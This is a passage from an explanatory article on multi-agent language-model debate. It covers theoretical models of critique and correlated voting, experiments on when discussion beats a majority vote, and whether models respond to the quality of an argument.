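Liu and colleagues add the solver's own criticism to Choi and colleagues' model. After reading the other answers, the solver adds m more counters according to its own assessment of them. Its critique advantage, δ, is the number of these counters it is expected to place on the right answer, minus the number it would place there if it merely followed its existing belief. If the solver already holds S counters and adds C in total this round, then

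E[p_t | earlier rounds] = p_{t−1} + δ / (S + C).

With no critique advantage, the last term is zero and discussion again changes nothing on average. Suppose instead that the solver from the earlier example adds two counters of its own and is expected to put 80% of their weight on the right answer. Then δ is 2 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.4. The round adds seven counters to the original five, so the expected gain is 0.4 / 12, or 3.3 points. If δ stays at 0.4, the next two rounds add only 2.1 and 1.5 points, because the solver has already accumulated more evidence.

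Meanwhile the vote loses power. The solvers read the same texts, and their answers become correlated. Liu and colleagues describe N solvers whose answers have correlation ρ as equivalent to

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five solvers are worth about 1.7. If five solvers who are each right 60% of the time all gave the same answer on half the questions, and answered independently on the rest, their vote would be right 64% of the time instead of 68%. The formula enters the theory through an upper limit on the group's error rate, which is above 100% for a group this small, so it shows the direction of the effect and not its size.

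If both effects operate, accuracy should rise in the first rounds and later level off or fall. Liu and colleagues saw this on three of their four sets of problems. On MATH500, accuracy fell as discussion went on. In one example, the task was to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which gives 2k + 2. One copy went on to find the coefficient of k, which was not part of the task, and gave 2 as its final answer. More copies adopted this answer over the next rounds. At the start, wrong responses to this problem were about three times as long as right ones, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the long texts dominated what the copies read.

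### When discussion beats a vote

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied discussion without training the models. They point out that discussion can beat voting only by recovering a right answer that a minority already holds or by leading to a right answer that nobody had at first. It can also replace a right answer chosen by the vote with a wrong one.

In one test, groups of four Qwen3-4B variants answered 300 multiple-choice questions. Their first vote was right on 72.3% of the questions. On another 11.7%, the vote was wrong but at least one member was right. Discussion corrected some of these answers, which raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. It also corrected some answers that every member had gotten wrong, which added 0.7 points, but changed some right answers to wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. The net gain was 4.0 points.

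The next table averages over four ways of forming the groups and five sets of questions.

| Rounds of discussion | Vote is right | At least one member is right | All members agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1% | 84.0% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 78.1% | 85.3% | 72.1% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 78.2% | 79.3% | 95.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. After that, the members agreed more, but their vote barely changed, and on about 6% of the questions the group lost its last right answer. Members who checked carefully would have kept more of those answers.

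Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the models respond to arguments or only to answers. They took questions to which a group had given both right and wrong answers, and showed one member reasoning with every mention of the answer removed. The reasoning was either sound or flawed, and both versions were the same length. They measured how the reasoning changed the model's log-odds for the right answer.

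Sound reasoning raised the log-odds of the right answer by 1.7 to 5.9, depending on the model and the questions, while flawed reasoning changed them by −0.3 to +1.1 (calculated from the published averages). An increase of 1.7 multiplies the odds by more than five. A model that simply followed whatever it read would have moved as far from the right answer after flawed reasoning as it moved toward it after sound reasoning. The models were therefore sensitive to the quality of an argument even when they couldn't compare its answer with their own. However, sound reasoning may also have helped them finish the problem themselves, which would produce the same pattern without any judgment of the argument.

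The effect of arguments was harder to see when the models had to write out an answer. They were right 32.5% of the time with no messages from other members, and 65.5% of the time with three short messages in favour of the right answer. When the messages left out the answer they supported, accuracy was only 31.5%. These short messages contained little reasoning, so the result does not contradict the earlier one, but it does show that a model can improve a great deal in a discussion just by adopting an answer that others state.

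### When the group agrees for bad reasons

Discussion encourages error-checking mainly when the models' answers differ. Suppose five copies of a model all correctly conclude that Henry rode 25 miles between his stops, but one never subtracts the 15 miles. MACA would put the flawed solution among those to reinforce, and Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning would give it +1. If the flawed solution were paired with a sound one, a revision that praised both would also earn +1. Training a model to judge its own solutions by answer labels likewise fails to penalize flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer.

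Liu and colleagues' models allow an unusually clean test of whether the skill carries over anyway. The two 4-billion-parameter versions solve problems almost equally well alone, so better solving could not explain a large difference in how well they judge solutions. Researchers could give both versions the VAIR solutions and sound solutions to the same problems, one at a time, with no rival answer to compare. If the version trained on revision caught more of the flaws without rejecting more of the sound solutions, it would have learned to read an argument critically even when nobody disagrees with its conclusion.
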